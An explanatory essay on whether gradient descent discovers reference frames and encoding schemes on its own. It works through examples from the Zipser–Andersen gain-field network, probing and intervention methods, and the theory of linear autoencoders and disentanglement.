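# Whether gradient descent finds useful encoding schemes, such as reference frames, on its own

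## What a reference frame is, and what it means to find one unaided

A reference frame is a set of coordinates for locating things relative to an anchor, such as an object, a body or a room. People switch between frames without noticing. They might describe a cup's handle as on one side of the cup, within reach of the drinker's left hand, or two metres from the kitchen door. These descriptions are anchored to the cup, the drinker's body and the room, so moving the cup can change the last two but not the first. An artificial neural network that predicts what a camera will see next, or steers a robot's hand, could often use such coordinates. Some researchers expect gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to produce them wherever they help. Others, including Jeff Hawkins, a founder of the research company Numenta and a co-author of *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), think designers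 must build them in.

### Networks, weights and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its units sit in layers, and each unit holds a number, its activity. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write the rule for a single unit as

a_i = ReLU( Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i ).

Here a_j is the activity of unit j in the previous layer, w_ij is the weight of the connection from j to i, and b_i is a constant called the bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 has an activity of 0.5 when its inputs are 3 and 2, and 0 when they are 2 and 3. The first layer receives the data and the last produces the answer. Nobody assigns a meaning to the hidden units in between, so if one of them tracks the position of a cup, it does so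 as a result of training.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) describes gradient descent as starting from some initial setting, working out which small change would reduce the loss most, making that change and repeating. For example, a network might have a single weight w that multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the squared-error loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so increasing w reduces the loss. Moving w against the slope by 0.05 times the slope's size takes w to 1.8 and the loss to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Large networks do the same with millions or billions of weights, using an algorithm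 called backpropagation to compute all the slopes together.

A representation is activity inside a network that carries information about the network's input or situation. An encoding scheme is the rule that assigns a pattern of activity to each value of some quantity. For example, a network could encode a horizontal position of 3 as one unit with activity 3, as a row of units in which only the third is active, as the sine and cosine of the position, or with overlapping lattices like those of the brain's grid cells. The choice of scheme is separate from the choice of reference frame, which determines what the position is relative to.

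Training data never fully determine how a learner should handle new cases. For example, a network might multiply each of two inputs by a weight and add the results, with only one training example, whose inputs are 1 and 1 and whose answer is 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit that example perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0) they give 1, 2 and 5. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these solutions is its inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples, a definition that *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) takes up. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes from the No Free Lunch theorems that a learner without any such bias has no grounds for predicting a case it has not met.

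Some of the bias comes from gradient descent itself. In the example above, gradient descent starts from zero, changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and arrives at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes this bias toward small weights in linear models and calls it implicit, because nobody designed the procedure to have it. Since gradient descent has a bias of its own, "unaided" has to mean without a bias that someone chose because it favours the frame in question.

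### A cup in a room

Let a cup stand at the point (3, 2) on the floor plan of a room, turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. In the cup's own coordinates, which start at its centre and turn with it, the handle is at (1, 0). To find the handle in the room, first turn its coordinates by the cup's angle, then add the cup's position. For an object at (X, Y) turned by an angle θ, a feature at (x, y) on the object lies in the room at

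(X + x cos θ − y sin θ, Y + x sin θ + y cos θ).

Rotating the handle's position in the cup's coordinates, (1, 0), by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), and adding the cup's position, (3, 2), gives (3, 3). The same rule puts a chip in the rim, at (0, 1) in the cup's coordinates, at (2, 2). If the cup moves to (5, 1) and its angle becomes 180 degrees, the handle is at (4, 1) and the chip at (5, 0). The stored coordinates of the handle and chip stay the same, and only the transformation changes. The transformation is specified by three numbers, two for position and one for angle, which together make up the cup's pose.

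The alternative to a reference frame is a table that lists where every feature is in every pose. With 100 by 100 positions and 36 angles there are 360,000 poses, so a cup with 20 features needs 7.2 million entries. A frame needs 20 entries, plus the three numbers that describe the current pose and a rule for combining them with the entries. It also reduces how much the learner has to experience, which matters more than the memory it saves. A learner with a frame who sees where the cup is chipped in one pose can predict where the chip will be in all the others, while a learner with a table has to find it again in each pose.

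Real networks can fall between these extremes. They can interpolate between poses in their training data, or use a reference frame for position and something like a lookup table for angle. Much of the evidence about trained networks concerns these mixed cases.

The cup's coordinates make an object-centred frame and the room's a world-centred one. A body-centred frame belongs to the observer. Put an observer at (3, 0), facing the cup along the room's second axis, and measure distances to the observer's right and straight ahead. The handle's coordinates then behave like this:

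| Frame | At the start | If the observer turns 90° to the right | If instead the cup moves to (5, 1) and turns to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Room | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (4, 1) |
| Observer (right, ahead) | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Neuroscientists call body-centred frames egocentric and usually group the other two as allocentric. They further divide egocentric frames into those that move with the eye, the head or the hand.

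An egocentric description can easily look allocentric. Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, gives the example of a window to the left of a door. This description depends on the observer even though it mentions only parts of the house, because the window is to the right of the door when seen from inside. Filimon therefore requires a cell with an explicit object-centred code to respond to "left of the object" wherever the object is relative to the observer. She suspects that the brain may have no such codes for space, and that what looks like one comes from egocentric codes plus mental rotation, learned rules or the recognition of familiar views. Her position is contested, but the criterion applies directly to artificial networks, where researchers can vary the observer and the object separately.

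Behaviour can mislead in a similar way, since a network's ability to find its way home doesn't show which reference frame it uses. An animal or a machine can find its way by path integration, which means adding up its own movements to keep track of where it is. Németh, Stojić and Nadasdy (2025), in *Navigating space and the developing mind*, argue that path integration works in both egocentric and allocentric frames, and that psychologists have been wrong to treat it as a sign of an allocentric one.

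### Can the network express it, does the loss favour it, does training get there?

Whether gradient descent finds a frame on its own is really three questions, and a network can fail at any of them.

Gradient descent can find the scheme only if the network can express it. If the cup's angle never changes, the rule for the handle is a weighted sum plus a constant, which a single layer can compute exactly. If the angle is an input that varies, the rule multiplies one input by the sine or cosine of another. Units that only add and clip cannot multiply exactly, but enough of them can approximate the product closely over any limited range. As Rothschild notes, sufficiently large networks can approximate a very wide range of mappings. Size does not always help, though. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) studies networks whose unusual activation functions confine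 them to a fixed family of functions, however many units they have. On a target outside that family, a network with 10,000 hidden units does no better than one with 10 and cannot even memorise the training examples.

A global optimum of the loss is a setting of the weights that no change can improve; a local optimum is one that no small change can improve. The usual loss depends only on the network's answers, so a table and a frame that answer every training example correctly both have zero loss, and both are global optima. For the frame to be the better solution, something has to make the table worse: too few units to hold it, a penalty on large weights, or data too varied for any table to cover. The frame can also be the worse one. If the cup never turns during training, the weights that handle rotation don't reduce the loss, and a penalty on weights will tend to remove them.

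Gradient descent does not always find a good setting of a network's weights, even when one exists. The textbook example is parity, which is whether an odd number of certain binary inputs are 1. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network of modest size can express any parity perfectly, but that gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs to learn parities in general. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so a network that computes the parity of 19 of the 20 relevant inputs does no better than random guessing, and the slope of the loss gives almost no information about what is missing.

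Furman and colleagues show that such failures can occur even when the loss favours the right solution and there are no bad local optima, dips in which training gets stuck. They study tree tensor networks, simplified relatives of neural networks that multiply their inputs together along the branches of a tree and can express the same hard parities. They prove that, for any target the model can express, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is also a global one. Training can still stall at saddle points, flat places from which a way down exists but is very hard to detect. For parity on n inputs, they show that one such saddle, around a half-learned solution, is flat to an order of at least n/2.

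Parity is a worst case. The cup is an easier problem because a slightly wrong angle puts the handle only slightly off, and the loss falls as the angle improves. But training can also fail to find a solution that the network can express in quite ordinary tasks. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) wrote textbook graph algorithms directly into the weights of networks, which then ran them exactly. This showed that the networks could express the algorithms. They then trained networks of the same kind on examples. The trained networks learned breadth-first search, which explores a graph in all directions at once, more readily than depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up. The difference remained after they controlled for the length and complexity of the worked steps in the training data. They tentatively suggest that gradient descent favours shallow,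 parallel procedures over long sequential ones.

### Supplying a frame without naming it

Designers can give a network a reference frame without writing one into its code. There are four common ways to do this, and most experiments use more than one.

The most direct aid is the readout target, the form in which the network receives the right answer during training. If the target is the handle's position in room coordinates, the last layer has to produce room coordinates, whatever the earlier layers do. If the target is the activity of 100 units, each tuned to its own patch of floor, it also supplies an encoding scheme. Targets can also cover intermediate steps in a calculation. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts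 it or leaves it open. The correct judgement depends on the relations between matching phrases in the two sentences, and the training set included those phrases with their own correct labels. The model got 88.5 percent of new cases right when trained with the labelled phrases and 54.5 percent without them. It may have built the structure, but the training set had supplied the parts.

The second route is architecture, the layout of units and connections. A layer that applies the same weights at every position of an image treats a cup on the left like a cup on the right, even before training. A layer that computes rotations already contains the formula for rotating the cup, so gradient descent only has to supply the angle.

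Penalties and limits on weights or activity also affect which code a network learns, but their effect is easier to overlook because designers have ordinary engineering reasons for using them. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, added to the loss. In the two-weight example, this adds 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0), which breaks the tie in favour of (1, 1). A penalty on activity can favour codes in which few units are active at a time. Requiring activity to be non-negative rules out some codes altogether.

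The choice of training data also affects whether a network learns a reference frame. If a network sees the same cup in thousands of poses, storing every view in a table takes a lot of capacity, which makes a frame worthwhile. The format of the inputs matters too. A network that receives its own movements as steps north and east already has axes fixed to the world, while one that receives "forward" and "turn left" has to compute which way it is facing.

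Every network has some architecture and some training data, so a result can still be valuable when these helped produce the frame. A frame that appears under mild, general conditions is a discovery of gradient descent. The value of a result depends on how much of the frame was there before training, and whether the frame still appears when the designers remove that part.

### How to tell whether a network has a frame

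The most common tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activity while the network's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the linear version, which does little more than take weighted sums of the activities, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. To look for room coordinates, one would record the hidden activity for many scenes, train a linear probe to output the handle's position in the room, and test it on scenes it was not trained on. If the probe succeeds, the hidden activity contains the handle's position in an accessible form.

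A probe's success shows less than it seems to. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with probes of language models. Much information can be decoded even from networks with random weights, so a high score means little unless it is compared with the score on such a network. A powerful probe can also memorise its training set. To measure this, researchers give the probe a control task with shuffled labels, which it can solve only by memorising, and subtract the control score from the real one. Probes also recover properties that were of no use to the network in its training. Finally, a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the quantity of interest. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that were trained to detect whether a statement is true but failed on negated sentences, apparently because they had picked up a feature that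 correlated with truth in the training set.

A linear probe can decode room coordinates that the network never computed. Suppose a network encodes only the handle's position relative to the observer, (0, 3), and the observer's position in the room, (3, 0). If the observer always faces the same way, the handle's room position is the sum, (3, 3), and the probe can do that addition itself. Letting the observer turn makes the test much stricter, because the conversion then requires multiplying by sines and cosines, which a linear probe cannot do on the raw coordinates.

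If every probe that researchers try fails, the information is probably absent, though the probes may just have been too simple to extract it.

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network to show this. It adds three numbers, and its three hidden units compute the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, even though that unit has no effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that trained networks can also contain unused information, for example as a remnant of earlier processing.

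An intervention tests whether a network uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. In Geiger and colleagues' version, the interchange intervention, the new activity comes from the same network running on another input. For example, when the adding network runs on (4, 5, 6), its first unit holds 9. The experimenter puts that 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the network used this unit as the sum of the first two numbers and then added the third, its output would become 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6, which shows that it does not depend on the first unit.

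For the cup at (3, 2), one would replace the activity thought to encode its pose with the activity from a run where the cup is at (5, 1) and turned to 180 degrees. A network that uses a frame should now place the handle at (4, 1) and the chip at (5, 0). Requiring both to move is a far more demanding test than requiring one to move, because if the handle moves and the chip stays at (2, 2), the network may hold a separate location for each feature and no shared frame.

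Interventions also have weaknesses. Changing a network's activity can produce a pattern that never occurs in normal operation, and the network's response to it may be meaningless. If the behaviour doesn't change, the network may just have used a second copy of the information. A successful intervention is evidence only about the units and inputs tested, so Geiger and colleagues require the match to hold for every pair of inputs before concluding that a network implements a given calculation.

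Generalisation to new positions can be tested without access to the inside of the network. The tester shows the network the chip with the cup in one pose only, then asks where the chip is when the cup is in a pose the network has never seen with that chip. A lookup table would fail because it has no entry for that combination. The held-out poses have to be far from the training poses, or the network could succeed by smooth interpolation without a reference frame. Success then shows that the network has something that works as a frame over the tested range, without showing what it is. Saldyt and Kambhampati distinguish effectiveness, which is getting the right answers, from faithfulness, which is getting them by the expected mechanism. Failure is also ambiguous, since a network may have a sound frame but misjudge the cup's angle in an unfamiliar view.

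The tests are most convincing together. Geiger and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, from random weights on the same sentence task as BERT. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, at 99.99 percent for BERT and 99.4 for the LSTM, but on new cases BERT scored 88 percent and the LSTM 46. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found that BERT partly implemented the tree of phrase relations that generates the right answers. They found no such structure in the LSTM.

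## A network learns to locate things relative to the head (from 1988)

When backpropagation became widely known in 1986, its advocates' main claim was that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain", as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Earlier methods such as the perceptron had relied on feature detectors that engineers wired by hand. Two years later, David Zipser and Richard Andersen used backpropagation to train a network to change reference frames, converting positions on the retina into positions relative to the head. The network's hidden units resembled neurons that Andersen had recorded in monkeys.

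### Hinton's family trees

The best-known early example of a network inventing its own encoding involves family relationships rather than space. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to switch on the output units for the right people. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about which people were alike. These 24 units fed into only six hidden units, so the network could not use a separate hidden unit for each person.

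Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees. Afterwards, one of the six units separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None encoded sex. Hinton's explanation is that the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. The network got all four of the held-back facts right in one training run and three in another.

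Generation works much like a coordinate here, because a person's generation and the relationship together determine the answer's generation. Hinton didn't give the network people's generations, but he did supply the six-unit bottleneck, separate groups of units for people and relationships, and a small decay of every weight after each step. Eight test answers are also weak evidence that the network generalises. Hinton later designed coordinate frames into networks, using what he called capsules.

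### Adding the eye to the retina

Because the eye moves in the head, a thing's position on the retina gives little information about where it is until it is combined with the direction of the eye. If a spot falls 10 degrees to the right on the retina while the eye points 5 degrees to the left, the spot is 10 + (−5) = 5 degrees to the right of where the head points. In general, h = r + e, where r is the retinal angle, e is the eye angle and h is the angle relative to the head. This is simpler than the cup example in the previous section because the frame shifts without turning.

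Zipser and Andersen first reported their network in *Nature*, and *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes it at greater length. The input layer had a 10 by 10 array of retinal units with centres 8 degrees apart. Each unit responded most to a spot at its own location and less to spots further away. Four more units encoded the eye's horizontal and vertical angles, with two units for each angle. The activity of one rose as the angle increased, and the activity of the other fell. All 104 inputs fed a small hidden layer, which had nine units in the illustrated simulations, and the hidden layer fed the outputs. The hidden and output units used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, rather than ReLU.

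They gave the network the correct head-centred location in one of two formats. In the monotonic format, the activity of two or four output units rose or fell steadily with the horizontal or vertical angle. In the Gaussian format, each output unit had a preferred head-centred location and responded less the further the spot was from it. Training started from random weights. Within about 1,000 trials the error was smaller than the 8-degree spacing of the retinal units, and with longer training it became extremely small.

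### How a gain field works

The neurons Andersen recorded came from area 7a, part of the monkey's posterior parietal cortex. People with damage to this region can often see normally but cannot reach accurately for what they see. In the recordings, a monkey with its head fixed looked at each of nine points in turn while a stimulus flashed at the same place on its retina. A cell that responded only to retinal position would respond equally each time. But one cell responded strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, weakly when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. The direction of gaze changed the size of the cell's response without moving its receptive field, the patch of retina in which a stimulus excites it.

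Andersen and Zipser modelled this as a product, A = G(e) × W(r). W is the response to a spot at retinal angle r, and G is a gain that depends on the eye's angle, e. A plot of the response against eye position is the cell's gain field. For example, a unit might respond best to spots at 10 degrees on the retina, where W is 20 spikes per second. If its gain is 0.6 when the eye is at −5 degrees and 0.2 when the eye is at 15 degrees, a spot at that retinal angle produces 12 spikes per second at the first eye position and 4 at the second.

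Several such units together can locate the spot, but one cannot, because its 12 spikes per second could also come from a spot farther from its centre and a higher gain. The example below uses four invented units, two at each of two centres. Each unit's retinal response is 1 at its centre and falls in a straight line to 0 at 20 degrees away. In each pair, one unit's gain rises with the eye angle and the other's falls. An output unit takes a weighted sum of the four units' activities.

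| Retinal centre | Gain | Activity for r = 10, e = −5 | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 + e/20 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 10 | 3.75 |
| 0° | 1 − e/20 | 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 | −10 | −6.25 |
| 20° | 1 + e/20 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 20° | 1 − e/20 | 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5 degrees, the angle relative to the head. If the spot moves to 0 degrees on the retina and the eye turns to 5 degrees, the activities become 1.25, 0.75, 0 and 0, and the same weights give 12.5 − 7.5 = 5 again. No unit in the table has a head-centred receptive field.

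With different weights, the same units would give the retinal angle or the eye angle instead. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review, describes gain-modulated populations as a basis from which other brain areas can read any frame they need. It adds that real receptive fields often mix eye and head coordinates, shifting only partway between them.

### How much of the match did training produce?

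After training, the hidden units behaved like the neurons. Their receptive fields were large and stayed fixed on the retina, while eye position scaled their responses. Most of the gain fields were planar, meaning the response changed at a roughly constant rate as the eye moved in a given direction. Researchers later compared trained units with the brain's grid cells in much the same way.

Zipser (1989) compared the hidden units with the neurons quantitatively in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*. When he measured total activity, all the hidden units had planar gain fields, compared with about 80 percent of the neurons. He also measured the visual response alone, by subtracting the activity present before the stimulus. By that measure, the share of gain fields that were planar or monotonic was 78 percent in networks trained with the monotonic format, 36 percent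 in those trained with the Gaussian format, and 55 percent in the neurons.

Training contributes little to the perfect score for total activity, because an untrained unit passes the test too. For a spot at a fixed place on the retina, a hidden unit's total input is a constant plus a weighted sum of the eye signals. When those signals are linear in the eye's angle, the sum is exactly a plane. The sigmoid can bend the plane but cannot put a peak in it, whatever the weights are. This is also why the model never produced the peaked gain fields that Andersen and Zipser found in 22 percent of cells.

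The multiplication also comes largely from the sigmoid. At its low end, the curve is nearly exponential, and an exponential turns sums into products. Suppose a unit's total input is −4 at rest, and a spot and an eye signal each add 1. The spot raises the unit's activity by 0.029 without the eye signal (from 0.018 to 0.047) and by 0.072 with it (from 0.047 to 0.119). Andersen and Zipser give this explanation themselves.

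Zipser reports that training smoothed the receptive fields and accentuated a single peak, usually moving it towards the edge of the retina. That makes sense for the monotonic format, since an output that rises steadily across the visual field needs inputs that do the same. But three of the most complex model receptive fields in his comparison with the neurons came from untrained units.

Some of the agreement between the model and the neurons also came from using several versions of the model. Training the units' thresholds, fixing them, and using the Gaussian format each produced a different relation between background activity and visual response. Andersen and Zipser matched each relation to a different share of the neurons. They describe their comparison of receptive fields as qualitative.

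### Which output format needs a hidden layer?

Zipser later recalled using a more elaborate network than the task required, since a single layer of linear units can add the two angles accurately. This is true of the monotonic format. If each retinal unit's weight is proportional to the angle of its centre, the weighted sum increases almost linearly with r, apart from errors near the edges. The eye units are already linear in e, so the output unit can compute r + e directly from the inputs.

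The Gaussian format is different. Take an output unit that should be active when the spot is at 5 degrees relative to the head and quiet when it is 15 degrees away from there. Without a hidden layer, its total input is A(r) + B(e), a part that depends on the retina plus a part that depends on the eye. It has to handle these four cases:

| Retina | Eye | Relative to the head | Output unit should be | Total input |
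|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | −5° | 5° | active | A(10) + B(−5) |
| −5° | 10° | 5° | active | A(−5) + B(10) |
| 10° | 10° | 20° | quiet | A(10) + B(10) |
| −5° | −5° | −10° | quiet | A(−5) + B(−5) |

The unit's inputs in the two active cases add up to A(10) + A(−5) + B(10) + B(−5), and so do its inputs in the two quiet cases. So the unit cannot have a high input in both active cases and a low input in both quiet ones. This holds for any weights and for any code that keeps the two angles in separate units. A hidden layer solves the problem with units whose response to one angle depends on the other, as in a gain field.

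In the Gaussian case, combining the two signals inside the network lowers the loss, and gradient descent found a way to do it. The task doesn't require gain fields in the monotonic case, but they appear because both signals have to pass through the same few sigmoid units.

In both cases the readout target supplied the head-centred frame, and training found a set of weights for an intermediate code. Zipser reports that any target format that encoded the head-centred location produced similar hidden units. Andersen and Zipser compared the result to a look-up table rather than a rule, and suggested that the parietal lobe builds such a table from associative memories.

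### The same units from a reward signal

Backpropagation sends each hidden unit a separate error signal, and few neuroscientists thought that the brain could do this. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1991), in *A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation*, replaced it with a single reward signal that every unit received. A conference paper, *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, by Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, explains the method. The network had 64 retinal and 32 eye-position inputs. Its hidden and output units were either on or off, at random, with a probability that depended on their input. After each trial the whole network received a payoff R between 0 and 1, depending on how close its answer was to the right one. Apart from a much smaller penalty term, each weight then changed by

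Δw = 0.3 × R × (x − p) × (activity of the sending unit),

where x is 1 if the receiving unit was on and 0 if it was off, and p is the probability that it would be on. If a unit had a 40 percent chance of being on, came on, and the payoff was 0.9, the weight from an active input rose by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.162. In this way units gradually become more likely to do whatever tends to precede a high payoff.

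The hidden units again had roughly planar gain fields and large, complex receptive fields, and weights learned with one method worked in a network built for the other. The gain fields therefore don't depend on backpropagation. They could still depend on gradient descent, because the reward rule uses random variation in the units' activity to estimate the gradient that backpropagation calculates exactly. The experimenters also still used the correct answer to compute the reward, although the units no longer received it.

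Mazzoni and colleagues also tested whether the networks could generalise or had only memorised a table of answers. Both kinds of network did extremely well on new combinations of retinal and eye position that pointed to head-centred locations from the training set. On entirely new locations they made some errors, though far fewer than untrained networks. This suggests that they had learned a smooth rule that is most accurate near the locations used in training. Training rarely got stuck in local minima. In about 200 simulations, this happened in roughly 5 percent of the backpropagation runs and fewer than 1 percent of the others.

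### Random hidden weights, and training without the answer

Sigmoid units produce gain fields almost automatically, so a hidden layer with random weights can support the transformation, but a trained layer can do it with far fewer units. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) fixed the hidden weights at random values and trained only the output weights on several tasks, including a coordinate transformation with noisy inputs. These networks did substantially worse than fully trained ones of the same size. Orhan and Ma cite a known theorem that, with n hidden units and d input dimensions, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the hidden units are trained, but only to 1/n^(2/d) if they are fixed. For d = 20, using ten times as many units cuts the error tenfold if they are trained, but only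 by about a fifth if they are fixed.

Testolin, De Filippo De Grazia and Zorzi (2017) reran the original experiment in *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models*, with less clear-cut results. They trained networks with 500 to 900 hidden units to locate a target relative to an effector such as the hand, using a Gaussian output map. Almost 80 percent of the hidden units had no gain field by their criterion, yet the networks located targets to within about 1.5 degrees. In networks this large, a minority of units with gain fields may be enough. The scoring may also have been lenient, because it used the output map's centre of mass. A plain sum of the separate signals can put that centre in the right place even if the map has no proper peak there. However, Testolin and colleagues report that a unit-by-unit error measure agreed with the centre-of-mass measure.

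Gain fields were much more common in networks that were never given the answer and only had to reconstruct their inputs, the retinal map and the positions of the eye and effector. Some were autoencoders, which learn by backpropagation to copy their input through a hidden layer. Others were restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn the statistics of their input with randomly switching units. In the Boltzmann machines, only about 10 percent of the units were purely visual. In the autoencoders, the result depended on a penalty that kept most units quiet. With a strong penalty, 60 percent of the units responded to both eye and effector position as well as the visual signal. With a weak one, most units had no gain field. In both kinds of network, a linear readout trained afterwards could usually recover the target's location relative to the effector. The hidden layer therefore already contained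 the information the readout needed, and the reference frame came from the readout's training target.

Zipser had already found that a network can develop coordinate axes while learning to copy its input. He trained one to reproduce a spot of light on a 10 by 10 array through two hidden units. The contour lines of their activity crossed at right angles everywhere, so the two units formed somewhat curved axes for the spot's location. Training again from other random weights produced the same axes, rotated by an arbitrary angle. Zipser had set the number of axes by allowing only two hidden units, and the axes gave positions relative to the retina because the input did.

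To learn to convert retinal locations into head-centred ones without being given the correct answers, a network needs some other clue about which inputs belong together. *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation* describes a model that uses timing. Primates move their eyes more often than their heads, so successive retinal images of a stationary object tend to share one head-centred location. A local learning rule that links inputs close together in time can then produce units that respond to that location wherever the eyes point. Andersen and Zipser had never found cells that respond this way, but *A Model of Self-Organizing Head-Centered Visual Responses in Primate Parietal Areas* notes that later experiments found head-centred responses in several parietal areas.

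Gain fields have since appeared in other networks that learned to add. The network in *Implementing a Bayes Filter in a Neural Circuit* (2015) developed them while learning to track an arm by repeatedly adding its velocity to its position. Rotation is harder, because a plain sum fails even in the monotonic format. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) also uses gain fields to convert an object's angular velocity from the world's axes to the object's own, but the designers chose the tuning of the 42 velocity units and 128 orientation units themselves.

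## Which codes are optimal, and which of them gradient descent reaches (theory from 1989)

When Zipser trained a network to copy a spot of light through two hidden units, each new set of random starting weights gave the same axes turned by a different angle. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, explained this kind of arbitrariness for networks of linear units, where many different codes have exactly the same loss. Later theorists studied what can make one code better than the others, and whether gradient descent then finds it.

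### Codes with the same loss

A linear autoencoder copies its input through a hidden layer of units that only take weighted sums. Let B be the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and A the matrix of weights out of it. An input x then produces the hidden activity Bx and the output ABx, and the loss is the squared difference between ABx and x. For any invertible matrix C,

AB = (AC)(C⁻¹B),

so a network with the weights C⁻¹B and AC gives the same output for every input and has the same loss. Only its hidden activity differs. For example, two hidden units could encode a cup at (3, 2) as 3 and 2, or as the sum and difference of the coordinates, 5 and 1. In the second case the output layer recovers 3 as half of 5 + 1 and 2 as half of 5 − 1.

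The same freedom can extend to the choice of reference frame. Suppose two hidden units have to pass on both the retinal angle r and the eye angle e. They could hold r and e, say 10 and −5 degrees. They could also hold r + e and e, which are 5 and −5 degrees, because the output layer can recover r by subtracting e from r + e. Both codes have the same loss, although only the second has a unit for the angle relative to the head.

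The loss does determine which subspace the code keeps. Baldi and Hornik proved that the best linear autoencoder with p hidden units keeps the first p principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and discards the rest. If the data are points scattered close to a tilted tabletop, two hidden units must encode position on the tabletop, but they can use any two axes on it that are not parallel. The loss has no bad local minima, only saddle points. Baldi and Hornik expected the matrix C that gradient descent arrives at to look random, and they suggested that this was why the hidden units in earlier simulations had contributed so evenly.

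### Why unlabelled data do not settle the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that looking for quantities that vary independently is not enough to find the right axes. For example, even if a cup's position along one wall varies independently of its position along the other, a learner that looks for independent quantities may not find those two positions.

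In the simplest case of their argument, the two positions, X and Y, are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. Then u = (X + Y)/√2 and v = (X − Y)/√2 are also independent and follow that bell curve. Any rule that turns X and Y into an image can be rewritten in terms of u and v, so both pairs produce the same images with the same frequencies. A learner given only the images therefore cannot determine which pair produced them, and if it separates X from Y, it mixes u with v. The same problem arises with other distributions, because one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, mix the factors in the same way, and then undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues show that there are always infinitely many alternatives in which every new factor depends on every old one.

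The theorem covers only learners with no inductive bias. Independent component analysis assumes that the factors combine linearly, and it can recover them as long as they don't follow bell curves. The practical question is whether the biases of existing neural networks suit real data.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a few noisy numbers. Training penalizes these networks when the numbers deviate from independent bell curves. The researchers compared six methods, each with its own version of the penalty, at six penalty strengths on seven sets of simple images, such as drawn shapes and cars. They trained each combination with 50 random seeds, then scored how well single numbers in the code matched single factors such as position or size.

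The method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores on average. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the other 41 percent came from the random seed. A run with poor settings and a lucky seed often beat a run with good settings and an unlucky one. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings chosen using labels did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7 percent of trials on the same images and the same score, but in only 54.9 percent when the researchers drew both again at random. These results are roughly what one would expect if the loss does not determine the axes and the starting weights do.

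These were separate, still images. Locatello and colleagues recommend studying learners that also have access to the order of events or the effects of their own actions. The self-organising model of head-centred cells in the previous section relied on timing.

### Penalties that break the ties

A penalty on squared weights (weight decay) removes some of the ties. An autoencoder with one input, one hidden unit and one output copies perfectly whenever its two weights multiply to 1, as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all do. Their sums of squares are 2, 4.25 and 100.01, so the penalty favours (1, 1), or (−1, −1), which has the same sum. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that, in general, the penalty narrows the matrices C that give equally good codes from all invertible matrices to only rotations and reflections.

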